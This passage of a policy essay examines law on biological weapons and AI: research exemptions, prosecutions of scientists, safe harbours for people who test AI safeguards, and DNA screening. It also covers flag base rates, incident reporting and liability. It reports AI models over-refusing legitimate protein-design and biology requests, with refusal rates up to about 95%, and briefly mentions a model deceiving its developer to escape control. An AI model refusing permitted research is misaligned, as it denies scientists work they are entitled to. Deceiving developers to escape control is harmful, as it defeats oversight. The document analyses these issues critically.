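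The burden is on the scientist and the institution throughout. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. A scientist who fails to recognise an unexpected danger may also lose funding, which comes close to punishing a mistake. Since agencies may treat one employee's violation as the employer's, a cautious university has a reason to refuse borderline projects that the national body might approve.

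An institution that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent checks, though ignoring this advice may affect its chances of getting federal money later. The White House acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop dangerous research everywhere. Foreign researchers face stricter limits. Federal money cannot go to life-science research in a "country of concern", or to research outside the United States by people or institutions of concern. Projects in other countries must meet American safety standards.

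The policy does not apply to purely computational work unless an entity of concern is involved, but a proposal needs the full review once it includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent based on a computer design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to have an interagency group monitor the use of AI in biology instead of banning funding for it.

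That boundary fits the evidence that a design remains a proposal until someone makes and tests it. But it leaves the first check to whoever builds the design, possibly a stranger who downloaded it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* recommends extending federal oversight to computational work and to private companies. The center also wants new rules to be narrow and aimed at preventing deaths on a global scale. Reviewing the few projects that design especially dangerous agents might stay within that aim, but reviewing every protein model would go well beyond it.

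The policy expressly allows researchers to develop essential medical products and defences against biological weapons. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) nevertheless reports fears among infectious disease and biosafety experts that it could weaken preparation for outbreaks. Their concern is reasonable, because an experiment that would improve a lawful vaccine can be ineligible for funding. Potentially dangerous work also faces a delay, because an earlier suspension of its funding continues until the agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees.

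A privately funded company can lawfully work outside the system today. If a criminal statute accepted only this kind of approval as a defence, that company could not use the defence because it would have no approval.

### Charges outside the weapons laws

Thomas Butler, a doctor at Texas Tech University, studied plague in Tanzania and brought samples home in 2002. Federal health agencies and the US Army had reportedly encouraged the research, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in *United States of America v. Thomas Campbell Butler* (2005). In January 2003, four days after the university warned him of a further investigation into his contracts with drug companies, Butler reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. The FBI arrived within hours. He eventually told agents he had destroyed the vials by accident.

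Prosecutors charged him with 15 crimes, nearly all connected with the plague samples, and later added 54 charges connected with his contracts. The jury convicted him on 44 of the contract charges but only three of the 14 plague charges. Those three were for illegally exporting a shipment of samples back to Tanzania, breaking the rules on transporting hazardous materials in doing so, and making a false statement on the shipping document. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI.

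The trial judge found that Butler had acted without "evil or terroristic intent". A government official testified that Butler would probably have received an export permit if he had asked, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Excerpt from Sentencing Hearing* (2004). Sentencing guidelines suggested 78 to 97 months in prison, but the judge imposed 24. Miller reports in *Supreme Court won't hear Butler case* that Butler served 19 months. He also lost his job and medical licence.

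Butler's supporters saw his prosecution as an attack on science. *Chill on Scientific Research*, a 2003 Los Angeles Times editorial, argued that the rules on pathogens were so contradictory that almost any accident or missing document could send a researcher to jail. Miller's *Nobel Laureates declare support for Butler* reported at the time that four Nobel laureates had condemned the prosecution. But most of the convictions were about money. For one set of studies, a drug company paid the university $2,400 per patient and paid Butler the same amount under a separate contract, apparently without the university's knowledge. Any government would also investigate a report of missing plague bacteria. It is less clear whether prosecutors would have brought 54 charges over contracts if he had studied something harmless.

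Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, had done much less to attract suspicion. In May 2004 he called for help after his wife died in her sleep, and police noticed the petri dishes and small food-testing laboratory he was using for art projects about genetically modified food and germ warfare. Federal agents detained him and seized his computers and the manuscript of a book, according to Opinio Juris' *The Collapse of the “Bioterror” Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (2008), whose writer had advised the defence. Tests showed the bacteria were harmless, and a grand jury refused to indict him for bioterrorism.

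Prosecutors then charged Kurtz with mail and wire fraud over bacteria worth $256, according to CAA News' *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008). A geneticist, Robert Ferrell, had given him the bacteria, which prosecutors said broke a contract between Ferrell's university and the supplier. Neither party to the contract had complained. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a minor offence. In April 2008 a judge dismissed the case against Kurtz as "insufficient on its face", meaning that the alleged facts would not have been a crime even if true. The government did not appeal, according to eipcp's *Artist cleared of all charges in precedent-setting case* (2008).

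The words "other peaceful purposes" fit someone like Kurtz, whose art might not have counted as scientific research. But neither he nor Butler stood trial for a weapons offence, so an exemption in the weapons statute could not end their cases. A legislature could help people in their position by requiring a senior prosecutor to approve any charge that arises from a biological weapons investigation, and by requiring agents to return lawful research material promptly. It could also lower the penalties for not having a permit when the researcher had no hostile purpose and would have been granted one.

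### Safe harbours for people who test AI

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from lawsuits or prosecution if they meet stated conditions. Testers of AI models could benefit from one because they try to obtain information that the law is meant to keep from attackers. An offence that requires hostile intent would not cover them, but Britain's offence of possessing information useful to terrorists could cover a tester who saves a model's dangerous answer. The tester would have to produce some evidence of a reasonable excuse, and the prosecutor would then have to disprove that excuse.

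For now, testers depend mostly on permission from the companies. OpenAI has invited people to try to defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards for a reward of up to $50,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. Someone who tried this without an invitation could lose their account. This lets a company choose who tests its models, and an independent researcher whose findings embarrass it may not be invited back. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked AI companies to promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith. Such a promise would help, but it would not prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges.

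Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025), from the Johns Hopkins center, propose a safe harbour for developers instead in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*. A federal agency would set standards for biological safety testing, and a second programme would accredit outside evaluators. A developer that passed could use its certificate as strong evidence of good practice if victims sued. They prefer this to a California bill that would let developers look for the most lenient certifier, and they worry that small companies and universities cannot afford the tests that large developers run. Their plan concerns civil claims against developers, so it would not protect a tester from prosecution, though a court could use the list of accredited evaluators to identify who was doing recognised work.

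A safe harbour from criminal charges could require testers to register, store dangerous answers securely and report serious failures to the developer. It could also exclude anyone who obtains biological material, because testing a chatbot's knowledge doesn't require any. Registration should be open to people without an employer and to foreign testers vouched for by a trusted government. The statute should also say that being outside the safe harbour is not evidence of guilt. Otherwise, the safe harbour would put testers who don't qualify at greater legal risk.

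### Evidence of a chilling effect

A law has a chilling effect when people give up lawful work because they fear breaking it. *Pathogen Security* reports that after the American rules on select agents became stricter, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable. The Los Angeles Times editorial made a similar prediction about the Butler case. Both warnings came from informed people, but neither included any measurements.

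Beatrice Dias and colleagues measured the effect of the new rules on research in 2010 by counting papers on two listed pathogens before and after the rules took effect. The numbers of papers and researchers grew, which does not suggest that scientists fled the field. But researchers joined and left the field more quickly than before, and the research money spent per paper rose roughly two to five times. The rules probably explain part of the extra cost, but government funding also grew very quickly after 2001, and a sudden rise in spending often buys less per dollar.

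The evidence that AI safeguards obstruct legitimate research is more direct. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design tasks, running each task five times per model. The tasks came in sets of three that differed mainly in whether the target was a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen or something more tightly controlled, such as a toxin. The models refused about 30% of the time overall, but individual models' rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. A biologist's access to help therefore depends heavily on which company's model they use.

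Models that refused more often did not always provide better protection. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any careful model should refuse, and three models answered almost all of them. To judge the other models, the researchers measured how much more often each one refused tasks about controlled targets than tasks about harmless ones. By that measure, xAI's Grok 4.20 did best, although six models refused more often.

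The measure rewards models for refusing tasks about controlled targets, even though those tasks still describe legitimate research. This matters a great deal to vaccine and drug researchers. One task is to produce a protein that binds tightly to a toxin. Such a protein might become an antidote, but a model scores better if it refuses. A model can therefore score well by detecting dangerous subjects, even if it can't tell whether the person asking is dangerous.

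bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, shows what a refused scientist may do next. The researcher and a colleague asked several models about a method used in analysing patient samples for infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and the colleague gave it 75%, while two Chinese open-weight models scored 85%. One question and one judge cannot rank the models. But a scientist who switches to an open-weight model has also left the company's monitoring behind, so an excessive refusal can cost some security as well as some research.

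Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and said it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Even after loosening the filters in August 2026, it said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It now offers a verification programme that lets life scientists use some of its models with fewer restrictions. The programme is in effect a private licence and, like most licences, it disadvantages people who have no institution to vouch for them.

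None of these refusals resulted from a criminal law. But a company that could be convicted because a user obtained dangerous help would have a strong reason to refuse more requests. It might then refuse biologists doing legitimate research, even if the offence did not mention them.

### One project under two exemptions

A hypothetical ten-person company wants to know whether an existing vaccine would still work against future forms of a disease. Private investors pay for the research. The company's own safety committee approved the plan, and a university abroad does some of the computer modelling. Halfway through, the scientists change the plan because of their results, and the committee approves the change a week later. Someone reports the company to the police.

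The weapons statute might contain either of these exemptions:

> **Purpose wording:** A person is guilty only if the prosecution proves that the work had no protective, genuine research or other peaceful purpose.

The approval wording is "It is a defence for a person to prove that a body recognised by the government approved the work before it began."

| Question | Purpose wording | Approval wording |
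|---|---|---|
| Is the company protected? | Yes, unless the prosecutor disproves its account | No, because only its own committee approved the work |
| Is the foreign university protected? | Yes, on the same terms | Only if the government recognises the body that approved its part |
| Does the late approval matter? | Only as evidence | Yes; the changed work began without approval |
| What if one scientist secretly plans an attack? | The prosecutor can rely on the secret plan, but the peaceful project may give the scientist an argument | With a recognised approval, the scientist would have a defence |

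A court applying the approval wording could convict the honest company and acquit a hostile scientist at an approved university. The purpose wording protects the company better, but "no peaceful purpose" could also acquit a member of a real vaccine project who wants a weapon as well. A drafter can avoid both problems by requiring proof that the defendant intended to cause harm, as the sample clause for the lone planner does. A peaceful purpose would then not excuse a defendant who also had that intention.

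With intention in the offence, a separate research defence could even do damage, because a court might conclude that scientists are guilty unless they can prove that it applies to them. A rule about evidence would be safer:

> A court may treat approval of the work as evidence that the defendant did not intend harm, but the lack of approval is not, by itself, evidence of intent to harm.

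## Detection, proof and preventive rules

An offence that depends on intent is useful only if investigators can find the few people with that intent. They might learn of a plan from an AI company, a DNA seller or a worried colleague, or they might learn of it only after people fall ill. Automatic warnings from AI companies could come earliest, but nearly all of them would concern innocent people. Checks on DNA orders and AI models can stop some attacks even if nobody identifies the attacker.

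### How a case would come to light

A company that runs its own model can scan conversations automatically, have staff read the alarming ones and tell the police. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets a communications provider voluntarily give the authorities a customer's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury. Otherwise the police usually need a warrant to read them. Congress passed the act in 1986, and courts have not settled how far it applies to chatbots.

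A company can also be sued for failing to report threats. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that it had failed to alert police to threats on its platform before the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. Staff may find a biological plot harder to recognise than a threat to shoot people, because most of the conversation could look like ordinary biology.

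The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Faisal (2026), in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*, quotes Gates's complaint that it is often unclear "who has the lead on bioterrorism defense" in the US government. A law requiring companies to report should name one office to receive the reports, with biologists on its staff to read them.

A DNA seller may notice a plot later, when someone tries to obtain the material for it. American attempt law is also easier to apply at that stage, because an order placed to carry out a plan could be the "substantial step" required for an attempt, which planning alone usually is not.

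If nobody discovers a biological weapon before it causes an outbreak, investigators have to use the organism to trace its source. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to build a national system for quickly determining whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, including tools that detect signs of genetic engineering. These tools might show that someone altered the organism, but prosecutors would still need other evidence to connect it to a particular person.

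### Why a flag cannot prove guilt

Suppose a million people use a chatbot for biology and ten of them are planning an attack. An excellent detector catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones:

True flags: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

False flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The detector is right about 99.9% of users, but only about one flagged person in 100 is malicious, because innocent users outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one. A flagged user is still about a thousand times as likely to be malicious as a user picked at random. That is a good reason for someone at the company to read the conversation, but not a good reason to arrest the user.

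Ten malicious users in a million may be too high an estimate. Biological agents account for only 0.02% of historical terrorist attacks, according to a medical study cited in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If there were one malicious user in a million, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

The number of innocent people flagged also depends on whether the 0.1% error rate applies to each user or to each conversation. If it applies to each conversation and every innocent user has 50 of them, each user has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999^50) of being falsely flagged at least once. The detector would then flag nearly 49,000 innocent people.

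When Anthropic searched its unfiltered conversations, nearly all of the 1,197 high-risk flags were on conversations from its own teams or deliberate safety testing.

Further evidence can quickly improve the odds. Suppose investigators check the 1,010 flagged people's purchases and backgrounds, and this leaves 90% of the malicious people and 1% of the innocent ones on the list. The list would then have about nine malicious people and ten innocent ones. A judge might approve a search on those odds, but no court should convict on them.

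This calculation assumes that errors in the two checks are unrelated, which is unlikely. A virologist whose questions set off the detector probably buys virology supplies too. If the second check wrongly kept 20% of the innocent people, about 200 of them would remain alongside the nine malicious people. Evidence unrelated to biology, such as a search for a target or a message about killing people, would separate the two groups much better.

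Companies should do the first review of flags. One person spending two hours on each could review 1,010 flags in about a year. If each flag became a 100-hour police inquiry, the same number would occupy more than 50 investigators for a year. A law that punished companies for missing a threat but never for reporting an innocent person would push them towards reporting everything. American banks, which must report suspicious transactions, filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year.

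### What a prosecutor would need

Under an offence like the sample clause for lone planners, a prosecutor has to prove an act and an intention to kill or seriously injure people. A conversation record could help prove both, but the prosecutor would first have to show who was typing, since people share computers and accounts. The court would also need the whole conversation, because a request that sounds like part of an attack plan might be for a novel that the user had been writing for weeks.

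The record should separate the user's words from the model's. If a chatbot raised a dangerous idea and the user changed the subject, the transcript contains the idea but little evidence that the user wanted it. The case against the user is much stronger if they asked for the idea, refined it and then bought something needed to carry it out.

Purchase records can show that someone did more than talk, though most laboratory supplies have innocent uses. A laboratory can identify an organism and may find that it is harmless, as happened with the bacteria in Steven Kurtz's house. Prosecutors could prove a strong case of possession without any conversation record, but if someone has only made a plan, that record may be nearly all the evidence.

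### Privacy, borders and private models

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their fears and their unpublished research. If companies kept every conversation for years in case the police wanted it, they would create a valuable target for thieves and give scientists a reason to avoid the best-monitored services. A narrower rule would require a company to preserve a conversation once its staff judged it dangerous, and would let the company delete the rest on its normal schedule.

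Ordering companies to search every conversation could also weaken prosecutions in the United States. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so courts generally accept what a private company finds on its own initiative. If a statute required the search, a defendant could argue that the company had acted as the government's agent and needed a warrant. Congress avoided this problem in its law on child sexual abuse images, which requires internet companies to report any they find but expressly does not require them to search for them.

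The user, the company and the victims may all be in different countries. An agreement between the United States and Britain, in force since 2022, lets each country's investigators request data on serious crimes directly from companies in the other. Without such an agreement, police may have to go through the other country's government and wait months. Extradition can be harder still, because treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. An American who, acting alone, planned a terrorist attack on Britain might have committed an offence under British law but not yet under American law. A country that made such planning a crime would therefore also help its allies extradite people who plan attacks on them.

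When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company can flag the conversation or hand over a record of it. Investigators would have to rely on the computer, purchase records and witnesses. As these models improve, checks on physical materials become more important, because they work the same way whichever model a person used.

### Screening orders for DNA

In synthesis screening, sellers of made-to-order DNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening software to the mid-2000s, when companies adopted it voluntarily. Many large sellers still screen by choice.

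In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to make screening compulsory. Their open letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but argues that screening is worthwhile whatever one thinks about AI. Its signatories include Sayash Kapoor, a well-known sceptic of claims about AI. The letter also asks sellers to keep records of orders, so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed.

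The AI companies gave up little by asking for a rule that would bind a different industry. But leading DNA makers, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed too. They have a commercial reason to support the rule, since companies that already pay for screening gain if their rivals have to pay as well. That isn't a reason to reject the rule, because careful companies are at a disadvantage without it.

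The White House issued its own policy on 5 November 2026. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. According to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research-training organisation CITI Program, the health department will keep a public list of these suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, whereas under the previous framework sellers mostly vouched for themselves.

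A Senate bill by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would cover the whole American market. The table compares it with the White House policy, using details of the policy from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | White House policy | S. 3741 |
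|---|---|---|
| **Buyers covered** | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Everyone in the United States |
| **Order records** | Sellers keep them for at least eight years | No set period |
| **Reports** | Flagged orders go to authorities such as the FBI | Sellers can submit orders of concern to a shared system; no express duty to tell the police |
| **Main penalty** | Loss of federal funding, with a ban of up to five years | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company |
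| **Status in early December 2026** | Issued; full force in October 2027 | Referred to a Senate committee in January 2026 |

The White House policy has stronger rules on records and reports, which an investigator would want most. But it does not cover privately funded laboratories or people working at home, and a later president can revise it. S. 3741 covers those buyers, but the Commerce Department would have to add any detailed duty to keep records. Legislators could combine the bill's wider coverage with the policy's stronger record-keeping. Recommendations published by the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, also call for screening of private orders and compulsory reports when a customer fails a legitimacy check.

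S. 3741 contains useful protections for researchers. Sellers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and customer checks would not apply to clearly harmless products. Customer information that sellers submitted would be exempt from public records requests. Independent scientists would not get the faster review, so the bill should set a time limit for checking customers who do not qualify for it.

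A similar House bill has been in the Energy and Commerce Committee since August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), which would support developing screening, appeared on the House schedule in July. Any of these bills not enacted before the present Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

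Even a universal rule would depend on people and money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, says that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have enough funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, since these help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that screening based on lists will have difficulty detecting future AI designs. S. 3741 would direct NIST to research models that predict what a sequence does.

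British ministers were considering a law of this kind in August 2026. According to The Star, it would require suppliers to verify that customers were legitimate and to tell the authorities about worrying orders. Britain has had only voluntary guidance since 2024. A British law could do little about sellers abroad, but a large market can influence them. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep their American customers, without waiting for a treaty.

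Nanoscale machines have no equivalent checkpoint. Until somebody finds a working method of building them, nobody can say which purchases a seller should check.

### Testing and reporting by AI developers

The Congressional Research Service points out that screening rules apply to sellers and their customers, not necessarily to the developers of AI models. No federal law gives an American agency broad authority over AI developers. In June 2026 President Trump asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models, but he did not require government approval for releases.

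The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

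California's definition of an incident mostly covers harm that has already happened, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control. A user's plan for a biological attack would probably not count. The 11 months when Anthropic's biological filters were off probably wouldn't count either, since no harm followed. Yet regulators could learn a great deal from a failure like that, and other companies could check for the same mistake. A better law would also require companies to report serious safeguard failures, and would protect a company that reported one promptly.

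Several proposals would go further. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want mandatory biological testing before release and monitoring for misuse afterwards, with tax credits and preference in government contracts for companies that accept independent audits. The Belfer Center's recommendations would let the government license private auditors to enforce safeguards. Private auditors could be quicker than a new agency, but a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. The government could reduce that risk by assigning the auditors.

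In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates calls the work "urgent" and proposes seven steps beginning in January 2027. The steps include safety evaluations before release, incident reports and stronger powers for regulators, according to *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026). Another step is better biological defences, with an AI-based early warning system. These defences would be useful whether an outbreak was deliberate, accidental or natural.

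A légal duty to test models is useful only if the tests are good. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, so a law can't reasonably require one before every release. It could require quick benchmarks each time and a laboratory trial at longer intervals, with the baseline stated in advance. For open-weight models, most of the duty has to apply before release, because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

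### Civil liability

In a civil case, unlike a prosecution, victims seek money and, in the United States and Britain, usually need only show that their claim is more likely true than not. Some other countries, such as Germany, require stronger proof. Victims usually claim negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

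The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would apply strict liability to the developers of the largest general-purpose models. It covers an event, or a series over 12 months, that does at least one of the following:

- kills 100 or more people;
- seriously injures 500 or more;
- significantly disrupts critical infrastructure;
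- causes $1 billion or more in property damage.

An attack on the scale of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, would qualify only through the disruption or damage it caused. Victims of smaller attacks could still sue under existing law.

Victims would need a lot of money and expert help to prove negligence when only the company has the evidence about a model's design. The institute argues that they can't prove it, but courts can order a company to hand over documents. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to pass the cost to smaller businesses. For an open-weight model, the developer would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that other people had altered.

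Strict liability doesn't remove the need to show that the model caused the harm. Suppose AI makes an attack *R* times as likely to succeed. If the attack succeeds and there is no other evidence, the chance that it would have failed without AI is:

(R − 1) ÷ R

In the Active Site trial, the best estimate was that AI made success at a typical laboratory task 1.42 times as likely. That implies a chance of 0.42 ÷ 1.42, or about 30%, that a given success depended on AI, and an American or British victim would have to show more than 50%. To win on statistics alone, victims would need evidence that AI more than doubled the chance of success. The trial's range of uncertainty includes that, but a court would learn more from the attacker's conversations with the model, which might show that it corrected a mistake the attacker had been making for months.

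Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a $200 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth buying. But if the company can pay only $500 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is $50 million. Even a developer that took strict liability seriously would save money by leaving out the safeguard. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, where rules that require safeguards in advance are most valuable.

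Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a liability safe harbour, which would give some protection from lawsuits to companies that adopt independent audits and strong testing. This would reward careful work, and companies might share more information if they had less to fear from doing so. But if an audited model still caused a disaster, some victims might receive nothing. A compromise would protect companies only from punitive damages, so victims could still claim for their own losses.

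### Insurance

Insurance can pay victims when a company cannot, and insurers can charge less or offer better terms to customers who take precautions. An insurer might require a DNA seller to have screening and good records, and an AI developer to have outside testing and prove that its filters are switched on.

The risk is hard to price because insurers have no losses from a confirmed AI-assisted biological attack to study. A pandemic would also produce claims in many countries at once, whereas insurers normally rely on only a few customers having a disaster in the same year. After COVID-19, many insurers excluded infectious disease from ordinary business policies.

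The Nuclear Threat Initiative also raises the problem that several organisations may share the work. An AI developer knows what its model can do, a researcher knows the purpose of the project, and a laboratory controls the experiment. If something escapes, each may blame the others, and so may their insurers. Contracts could settle in advance who has to check what and whose policy pays first.

Governments have dealt with similar risks from nuclear power by requiring operators to carry insurance and limiting what they owe beyond it. A comparable scheme could require AI developers to carry insurance up to a fixed sum, and a fund paid for by the whole industry could cover damages above that. Victims would be more likely to receive some compensation, but careful developers would help pay for careless ones' mistakes unless each company's contributions depended on how well its safeguards performed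 in independent tests.
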